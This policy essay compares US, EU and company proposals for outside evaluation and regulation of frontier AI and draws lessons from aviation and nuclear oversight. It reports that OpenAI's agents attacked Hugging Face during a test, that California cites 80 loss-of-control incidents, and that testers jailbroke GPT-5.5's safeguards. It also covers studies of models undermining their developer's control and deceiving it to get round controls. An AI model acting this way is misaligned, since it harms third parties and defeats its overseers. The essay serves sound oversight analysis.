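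California's legislators have also considered two bills about AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have been optional, but certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. This is risky because developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the protection would reduce what they stand to lose if the certifier is wrong.

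The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority much more power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. But the Commission does not approve models before release, so it may learn of a problem only once people are using the model.

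The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, promising to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump supported outside evaluators, but nobody settled who would fund them, what they could see or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

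The federal government may nevertheless already be stopping releases. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers cannot know what would satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whether a release was delayed for safety or political reasons.

### How the schemes compare

The three companies' plans rely on different institutions. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with developers. It would also require developers to hire an auditor every year.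 Anthropic (2026) would require independent evaluators and a government agency that can act on their findings.

The table also includes the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have since invited in.

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the developer or checker discloses | Whom the checker reports to | Can it stop a release? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No outside checker | Does not apply | Safety framework, serious incidents | Does not apply | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
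| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | European Commission | European Commission | Documents and model access, on request | European Commission | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | Left open | Left open | Left open | No | No legal penalty |
| Google's plan | The developer | The developer pays auditors, the industry funds the FARO | Public safety framework, confidential audit report | The FARO | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
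| OpenAI's plan, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | Public safety reports, with redactions | Not spelled out | No | "Enforceable consequences", no amounts |
| OpenAI's plan, test before release | Congress, by naming CAISI | The government | Test findings and the developer's response | The government | No | "Enforceable consequences", no amounts |
| Anthropic's plan | The developer, or the agency by lot in some cases | The developer, a common fund or the government | The evaluator's published review | The public and the agency | The agency could, in some versions | Fines that rise with revenue and repetition |
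| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled | Not settled | No such power announced | No legal penalty |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Published findings, with limits | OpenAI and the public | No such power announced | No legal penalty |

None of the three company plans is law. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt a federal version of the state laws and then override state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own plan.

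Fatima Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's plan provision by provision in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) warns that Congress could override the state laws at once, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. Until those tests were ready, developers would be subject to neither the state laws nor the tests.

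### A test that cannot hold up a release

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would first build its staff and expertise. The law would then require developers of the most capable models to submit them for testing before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend improvements. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but would decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

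Publishing the findings would put some pressure on a developer, because a company that ignored a warning would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and, if something went wrong, a court. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which would give a developer with government customers a commercial reason to wait.

Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for the worst ones. The release can still go ahead after a warning is published, and a lawsuit would come too late to undo a catastrophe. OpenAI's plan is therefore weakest on catastrophes, which are its main focus.

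The deadline makes this worse, because a developer can release a model without CAISI's report if CAISI is too busy to finish in time. Suppose five developers each release a major model every 110 days, or about 17 models a year in total. A single team that needs six weeks for each model could test eight or nine a year. Roughly half of the models could be released without a finished test, even if every developer obeyed the law. The FAA's Boeing office had a similar problem when it had too few engineers, but it could at least withhold a certificate.

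In Britain, where testing is voluntary, the government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in six hours found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, though the public had to take OpenAI's word for it.

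OpenAI's main argument for leaving the decision with developers is that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". An agency with a veto and a small staff could also delay useful products for months because nobody is free to test them. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put one government censor between a company and its customers. She suggests that if the agency misses a deadline, the deadline could be extended for a limited time instead of the developer getting automatic permission. This rule is better because it would still protect developers from endless delay and would remove the incentive to submit a model when the agency is overloaded.

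### Whether the government should do the testing

OpenAI's annual audits and regular technical assessments both depend on private assessors, most of whom do not exist yet. CAISI would have to write standards for them, certify them and help pay for new ones. Khan questions whether any of this is necessary. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there is too much work for public staff, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to set up, and developers would not be paying them.

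The difficulty for CAISI is hiring experts. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for the agency, slightly less than the nuclear industry spends on INPO. Khan says that testing takes relatively little computing power, so the scarce resource is experts, whom AI companies can pay far more. OpenAI wants CAISI to have special powers to hire quickly, but Khan points out that these would not close the pay gap. Many of these experts would also come from the companies CAISI tests, and OpenAI's plan has no rules on when they must step aside from a case or how long they must wait before returning to those companies.

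Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would also depend on developers for its measurements, because it would develop them jointly with the companies and partly from data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, because the companies hold much of the knowledge. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over what they contain. A regulator that can't do this would depend on developers much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

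### Anthropic's FAA for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model, and names the FAA as an example to follow. He compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed. He would require outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do so.

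Anthropic's proposal would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, which is stricter than the FAA's practice of using Boeing employees as designees at Boeing. The evaluators would see the full version of the developer's latest risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. They would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about how large the risk is. They could generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them, as long as they protected confidential information.

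The company's formal plan is more tentative than the essay about the power to block. It presents government review as one of several "possible approaches" and says policymakers could start with something lighter. In the fullest version, an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
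- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

The rule about time and access is particularly useful because it gives a developer a reason to cooperate. An evaluator who has seen too little could block the company's release. OpenAI's assessors have no such protection, and neither did the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. That team began with two days on site and ended with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It had so much material to review that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered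 significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent the government from abusing its power, such as requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy or to apply the same standard to every model of similar ability. These safeguards would address ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria. But another suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If a private evaluator missed a danger that the agency's staff had found, the agency might have to allow the release. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency order a second evaluation.

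A stronger objection to any veto is that the tests are not very good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model will behave elsewhere, so a regulator with a veto could block a safe model or pass a dangerous one. The tests' limits are a reason not to read too much into a pass, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide alone, because the developer relies on the same tests and also wants to sell the model.

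Critics may also accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted when the plan came out. The plan's thresholds partly address this concern. It covers only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and a company of that size can afford an evaluator. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan. Because that plan sets no threshold, nobody can yet tell whether its audits would work as a "tollbooth" for new competitors.

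### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google makes the fullest argument based on speed and expertise. Its FARO could pay market salaries and so hire people a government agency would struggle to attract, some of whom could have security clearances. It could also change its standards as quickly as the technology changes. Google compares FARO to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, and to the body that sets reliability rules for the American power grid.

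On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

A regulator can take industry money without being weak. If every developer must contribute, no single company can punish the FARO by taking its business elsewhere. The individual auditors would be more exposed to that pressure, because each developer would hire its own. The FARO's board would include both industry representatives and independent directors. Google presents this as a balance between safety and "speed to market", which is similar to the dual mandate that Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission.

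The audits would be narrow. To begin with, an auditor would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published framework. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, such as the summaries developers publish with each model. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO.

Google cites consistency and the protection of trade secrets. But an auditor limited to a fixed list of documents will find only what someone chose to write in them, and would have missed the problem with Boeing's door plug. As with Responsible Care's certification, a company checked against its own rules can also pass because those rules are undemanding.

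The confidentiality in Google's plan is easier to defend. INPO also keeps its reports on nuclear plants private, but it has the industry's insurer and the NRC to back it up. Google's plan leaves open whether the FARO could block a release and what a developer would lose by failing an audit. The supervising agency could veto the FARO's decisions, but that would not help much if the FARO had little power to decide anything.

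It is unclear whether Google wants audits to be compulsory. Under its full plan, developers would be expected to "engage with" annual audits and could later have to submit their models to more demanding ones. But Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in a blog post introducing the plan. If audits are optional, the developers the public most needs to know about would be the least likely to agree to them.

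### What developers would have to report

Outside checkers can do little about incidents they don't know about. Anthropic's plan would give developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the government, and OpenAI's would also require reports. Both companies wrote their plans in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it is doubtful that either plan would clearly have covered it.

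OpenAI's definition refers to incidents "involving deployed models", so it may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during a test. Anthropic's counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The attack might have qualified under another category, for models that deceive the developer to get round its controls, but that could be disputed at length. Khan cites the discouraging precedent of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

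A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model reaches a computer system its developer did not have permission to use. This would have covered the summer's attacks regardless of whether the model was on sale or anyone was hurt. It would also produce many reports of minor events, so regulators would need enough staff to sort them.

Redactions raise a similar problem. OpenAI's proposal would let developers remove trade secrets and security details from their public reports. That is reasonable, but the annual auditor would not have to check whether they had removed anything else. Khan proposes that developers also file the unredacted version with a regulator. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would read the unredacted version and say publicly whether the redactions were justified, which would make it harder for a developer to redact a result just because it is embarrassing.

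### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Two months later, OpenAI announced its first four pilots, which it linked to the White House accord.

The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the company's control of them, and whether anyone could tell. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to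 a contractor's than an auditor's.

These are serious organisations working on important questions, and no law required OpenAI to invite them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots for those reasons but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though they can ask for others. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Boeing's designees worked under a similar rule when they contacted the FAA.

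Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. Apollo accepted that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some limits are sensible, because anyone who can copy an unreleased model is a security risk. But this is a much weaker reason to limit conversations, since an employee who thinks a test was badly designed can say so without revealing how to build the model.

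Apollo negotiated some protections for what it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce has less freedom, since it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

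The most important omission is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. OpenAI's plan for Congress would require this check every year, so the company could start now by asking one of the four to do it.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

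Accenture has the expertise and staff to start quickly, which small nonprofits may lack. Anthropic says that the rules on funding and access are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. But the arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June plan, which would require evaluators to be free of major conflicts of interest, because a critical report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee.

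The plan contains better options. The government could pay evaluators, or developers could pay into a common fund. The government could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least when the stakes are high. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a developer that can choose will pick that one every time, but would get it only one time in five under random assignment. Developers could set up a common fund and random assignment themselves without waiting for Congress.

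Funding is a problem even for evaluators with no conflict of interest. Most are small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model". If developers are their only reliable customers, evaluators will find it hard to risk offending them.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three staff, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders cannot judge who is right, but in either case the firings may discourage other employees from talking.

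The courts may get some of this information before the evaluators do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike the embedded evaluators, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it usually starts after the harm has occurred.

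Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for Congress would protect employees who report safety concerns to regulators or other "appropriate" recipients. Neither plan makes clear whether evaluators invited in by the company count as such recipients. Congress could settle this by naming evaluators in the law.

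## Whether lessons from older industries apply to AI

Google based its proposed AI regulator on bodies that oversee brokers and the power grid, and Anthropic's chief executive cites the FAA as a model. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, researchers began using nuclear safety regulation as a guide for AI companies relatively recently, perhaps prompted by policies such as the EU's AI Act. A lesson from nuclear power or aviation applies to AI only if AI resembles that industry in the ways that made the lesson true.

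### The arguments for and against self-government

Defenders of self-regulation argue that developers have their own reasons to protect their models and prevent harm. A developer loses valuable property if someone steals its model, and its reputation suffers if the model causes harm. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out this argument before questioning it. The study adds that many developers have the money and skill to protect their models without the government's help. Some people in the industry also think the danger is exaggerated. Meta's chief AI scientist, for example, called fears about advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023.

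The FAA speech *Pillars of Safety* makes a related case for cooperation, arguing that working with industry "doesn't lower the bar on safety" but lets the agency raise it. However, this defends partnership with a regulator, not companies governing themselves.

Simpson and colleagues make a careful academic case for voluntary initiatives, arguing that industry bodies can use developers' expertise and resources to deal with new risks without burdening companies excessively. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. From these they derive five recommendations for industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators, so their case for voluntary action still includes a role for governments.

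Some of the earliest arguments against relying on self-regulation came from inside the companies. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called self-regulation an important first step but "unlikely to provide sufficient protection". The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although they did not all endorse every claim or speak for their employers. One of them, Miles Brundage, has since left OpenAI and helped found Averi, which aims to set standards for AI audits (*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*). Mitch and colleagues also cite former employees of AI developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow progress.

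The leading developers have since moved closer to the critics' position. By June 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all proposed federal rules that included outside checks. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack weakened the argument from self-interest, because OpenAI failed to contain its agents despite having strong commercial reasons to do so.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

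The 737 MAX, Challenger and Deepwater Horizon are famous because they ended in disaster. They show how safety checks can fail, but not how often. Defenders of delegation can point to the excellent safety record of American airlines, which fly aircraft that manufacturers' employees helped to approve.

Studying only failures can also make a harmless condition look like a cause. Suppose a regulator delegates work on 100 aircraft programmes and five end in disaster. Investigators find undue pressure on designees in four of the five. If 40 of the 95 successful programmes also had such pressure, about 9 per cent of the programmes with pressure ended in disaster, compared with 2 per cent of those without it, so pressure looks dangerous. But if 76 of the successful programmes had it, the disaster rate was 5 per cent with or without pressure. Someone who read only the five accident reports could not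 tell which was the case. The undue pressure that Boeing's designees reported in 2016 would explain much less if designees on trouble-free aircraft had reported just as much.

Studies of successful self-regulation make voluntary bodies look more reliable than they may be in general. Simpson and colleagues, for example, chose aviation and nuclear power as industries where consortia "have been key to improving safety outcomes". Both industries also had a strong regulator.

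A survey of all comparable cases would be better, but there are hardly any. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only seven that were even somewhat similar to AI, and enough information to examine six. According to the paper, there are so few because powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses are rare, and governments developed many of them. Six cases are too few to calculate a meaningful failure rate.

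The best evidence from the older industries does not rely on cases chosen because they ended in disaster. Researchers studying Responsible Care compared thousands of chemical plants, whether or not anything had gone wrong at them. Government auditors criticised the FAA's oversight of designees before either 737 MAX crash.

A good safety record would not prove that self-regulation works for AI either. At about 17 major releases a year, frontier developers would make about 170 in ten years. If each release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, there would still be about an 84 per cent chance of getting through the decade without one. Self-regulation would appear to have worked, even though the risk was far higher than the public would accept from an airliner.

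### What RAND found in seven sets of security rules

Mitch and colleagues partly avoid the selection problem because they chose their cases for variety. They compared American rules that require companies to protect sensitive data or physical sites. They count seven such regimes, though one of their tables lists eight. The study covers security against theft, sabotage and misuse, which is narrower than safety, but the same question applies of whether companies do what they promise.

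| What the rules protect | Who led | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' health records | Government | The health department relied mainly on companies' self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread non-compliance. |
| Defence information held by contractors | Government | Contractors vouched for their own compliance. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. |
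| The electricity grid | Industry, later with government | Some companies did not fully follow the voluntary standards. |
| Payment-card data | Industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses could still get certificates. |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | Government | Approval took so long that some agencies used uncertified services. |
| High-risk chemical plants | Government | Officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. |

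The health and defence cases most closely resemble an AI developer certifying its compliance with its own framework. In both, officials learned how poor compliance was only when someone other than the certifying organization checked it. The Defense Department now requires many contractors to have independent assessments.

The power grid shows how long a voluntary system can last without working properly. Power companies set up their voluntary body after a 1965 blackout that cut off more than 30 million people. The body eventually asked for legal powers because it could not make every company comply. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

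Government control did not guarantee success. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. AI should be easier to supervise in this respect because it has only a handful of frontier developers.

The study cannot show which regime produced the best security, because there is little public data on how often the companies suffered breaches, and a company can fail an audit without losing data. Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards highest for security and self-regulation lowest, and they reverse the order for keeping companies' costs low. These ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. Still, there is little public evidence that AI developers are an exception. When researchers scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House, 11 got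 zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

### Whether AI has standards to check against

An aircraft designee checks a design against written regulations and sometimes against a numerical limit on how often a system may fail. Other industries also have written requirements to check against. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points to the ISO 26262 standard for cars and to British regulations that have required safety cases for offshore installations since 1992. It notes that frontier AI lacks relevant standards, though voluntary commitments may help fill the gap.

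AI most resembles the older industries in security. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on established sources, including the US government's catalogue of security controls and an international standard for managing AI, but each company used its own mix. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety frameworks and standards*, compared developers' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards and found both similarities and differences. A company could follow a risk-management standard perfectly and still not know what level of danger should prevent a model's release.

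There is no shared pass mark for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says that audit results are hard to compare because developers view risks differently and do not measure them in a standard way.

An auditor's independence matters more when there is no firm standard to apply, even though the lack of one may seem to favour self-government. An outsider with the data can repeat a manufacturer's calculation if the rule allows one failure in a billion flight hours. But whether a risk is "small enough" depends on who is judging, and a developer's employee has a reason to be lenient. Aviation also relies partly on such judgements. Its numerical limits did not protect the 737 MAX, because Boeing chose the hazard class for MCAS by judging how pilots would react.

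Rules for AI could follow a more flexible model from the chemical industry. The American security programme for chemical plants set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each plant decide how to meet them. This suits a field in which nobody yet knows the best methods. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies may invest too little under such rules unless someone reviews their plans, and that reviewers may disagree about what is enough. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", like the body that inspects American accounting firms. This could at least make reviewers more consistent with one another.

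### How aviation learns from confidential reports

From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Stellar CAST* (2007). In 1997 the government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study the causes of accidents and agree on remedies. Besides studying crashes, they needed to hear about mistakes that had nearly caused one, because crashes were rare and could be studied only after people had been harmed.

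People rarely report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. Aviation's main reporting programmes, which NATA (2018), a trade association for aviation businesses, lists, deal with this in different ways:

- **Aviation Safety Reporting System.** NASA runs this system, so reports do not go to the regulator. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's staff remove identifying details before adding the report to a database. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but not if it involved a crime or an accident.
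- **Aviation Safety Action Program.** An airline's employees report to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. The committee looks for a remedy, such as extra training, instead of a punishment.
- **Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program.** The company reports its own violations and corrects them, as Boeing has often done.

Another programme combines these reports with other information from about 185 sources. Analysts use it to look for events that tend to come before accidents and to check whether earlier remedies are working. Suppose ten airlines each record two dangerously steep approaches to the same airport in a year. No airline would see a pattern in its own two reports, but an analyst with all 20 would have good reason to examine the approach.

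The FAA (2016) limited this protection, saying it would still act against intentional recklessness, falsification and repeated failures. Without the exception for repeated failures, a company could report the same violation every year and never fix it.

The FAA credits the safety team's approach with cutting the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 83 per cent over ten years. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports a 95 per cent fall in deaths per 100 million passengers. The agency is judging its own programme. The team also began after an unusually deadly period, so the death rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. But sharing so much information very likely helped.

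### Whether AI has an equivalent

AI has some parts of an incident-reporting system like aviation's. California's law requires developers to report serious incidents, and several companies disclosed attacks by their models in 2026. Those reports come from the companies themselves, much like Boeing's disclosures. An engineer who sees a near miss that the company would rather keep quiet is in a weaker position than a pilot who writes to NASA. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 is unlikely to encourage anyone to come forward. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites work on designing reporting systems for AI accidents and near misses, modeled on those in nuclear power and aviation.

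AI developers would find it difficult to copy aviation's system of anonymised incident reports. Removing an airline's name from a report about a bad landing can hide who was involved, because there are many airlines and many bad landings. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a detailed report could identify the company even without its name. AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Knowing about a precursor to an accident on a 737 may be useful for decades, whereas a developer may have replaced a model before anyone finishes analysing its near misses.

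AI failures can be easier to investigate than aviation accidents, because a developer can record everything a model does and often run the test again, while accident investigators may have only a damaged flight recorder and a pilot's memory. The records and repeat tests would make shared reports more informative, if companies keep the records and let others see them.

Reporting systems are better at revealing problems that arise in operation than mistakes in a new design. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that managing aviation risk must start during design and continue through testing. The most useful warnings about MCAS came from Boeing engineers before the aircraft entered service, and a reporting system for airline pilots could not have collected them.

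The more serious difference is how much harm accidents could do before the industry learns from them. Aviation was able to improve after 13 fatal accidents in two and a half years because each one had a limited number of victims. If the worst AI accident could kill thousands of people or more, developers cannot wait for a dozen accidents to learn from, so they need near-miss reports even more than airlines do.

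### Whether one developer's disaster would hurt the others

Rees argued that nuclear companies policed each other because an accident at one threatened them all. A disaster at one AI developer could similarly lead to strict new rules for the rest. But AI developers compete for the same customers, which nuclear utilities mostly did not, so a developer might gain from a rival's accident. Airlines that cancelled their DC-10 options, for instance, still needed aircraft, which other manufacturers could sell them.

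Developers' behaviour since the Hugging Face attack suggests that their shared risk has not yet made them police one another. Anthropic and OpenAI each invited evaluators it had chosen, and neither gave the other a right to inspect. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, companies that want to join must publicly acknowledge the risks and show that they can build frontier models. These conditions provide far less oversight than INPO's regular visits to nuclear plants.

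Liability law could create a stronger shared interest. A blogger, aashishreddy, explains that a reactor accident could cost far more than its operator owned, and argues that further spending on safety would then not reduce the operator's expected costs. This is true of spending that makes an accident smaller but still ruinous, but not of spending that makes one less likely. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. Halving the damage would save the developer nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. Cutting the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would save the developer an average of $1 billion a year, but would save society $10 billion. The developer therefore has some reason to prevent disasters, but far too little.

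A law could also make developers share the cost of each other's disasters, as American reactor owners must. Suppose five AI developers each had to pay $5 billion towards a disaster at any of the others, and each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing one. On average, each developer would pay $200 million a year for its rivals' disasters, and the five together would pay $1 billion. An inspection body with INPO's annual budget of about $110 million would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 11 per cent.

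That calculation assumes the inspectors have some power. Mitch and colleagues found that the industry bodies for the grid and payment cards still depended on government-authorised powers. An AI body without such powers would have to rely on peer pressure and publicly naming members that failed. They point out that the threat of being named could discourage some companies from joining.

### Whether the developers' expertise favours self-government

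AI developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and the gap may be wider than in aviation. Governments are also slow. Officials went a decade without updating cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, so they will struggle to keep up with companies that release a major model every few months.

But developers who know more than the regulator can still know too little about their own models. Anderljung and colleagues identify three problems that are difficult even for the developer: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a released model is hard to protect from misuse, and its capabilities can spread quickly. An aircraft designer chooses how the flight controls work, whereas an AI developer trains a model and then has to find out what it can do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* sensibly concludes that unprecedented capabilities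 give companies strong reasons to assess risks, and governments strong reasons to want to see what the companies are building.

Outsiders are also better placed to check AI models than they were to check aircraft. Downer argued for relying on the maker's engineers because only they knew enough to judge a modern aircraft. But the British government testers who got round GPT-5.5's safeguards only needed to know how to attack the model, not how to build it. Expert outsiders with good access can therefore find important faults that the developer has missed, which is a reason to give more of them that access.

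The speed of AI development is a better argument against detailed technical laws than against outside checks. A law can require developers to submit their models for testing and report what goes wrong, while leaving the tests to specialists who update them often. Anderljung and colleagues similarly want standards that can change quickly and that developers don't set alone. They also acknowledge that overregulation could delay valuable uses of AI.

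The FAA's defence of partnership is less convincing for a young industry. The speaker in *Pillars of Safety* said that many drone and commercial space companies lacked experience of aviation and did not understand its safety culture. AI developers have had even less time to build such a culture, and their regulators have had little time to learn which developers' judgement they can trust.

### Competition between companies and countries

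Mitch and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom", in which each company neglects security because it expects its rivals to do the same. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $200 million if its rivals also waited, but $1 billion if they did not, because customers would switch. If the developer values the extra safety at $500 million, it will do the testing only if it trusts its rivals to do the same. A shared promise to test might be enough if someone can verify that each company keeps it.

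But a developer that skips the test while its rivals wait could win their customers. If those customers are worth more than $300 million, it gains by breaking its promise, and so does every other developer in the same position. Verification alone would then not be enough, because a company that got caught would still profit unless it was penalized. Common rules reduce this pressure but do not remove it. Boeing and Airbus both needed certification for their aircraft, and Boeing still hurried to catch up.

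Competition with China is harder to deal with. Strict American rules might slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious argument against burdensome safety measures, but it does not favour self-government. A two-month delay helps a foreign competitor equally whether the company or an agency ordered it. Apart from the work of checking compliance, a rule slows developers more than self-government only if it requires precautions they would not take voluntarily. The supposed advantage of self-government is therefore that developers would take fewer precautions.

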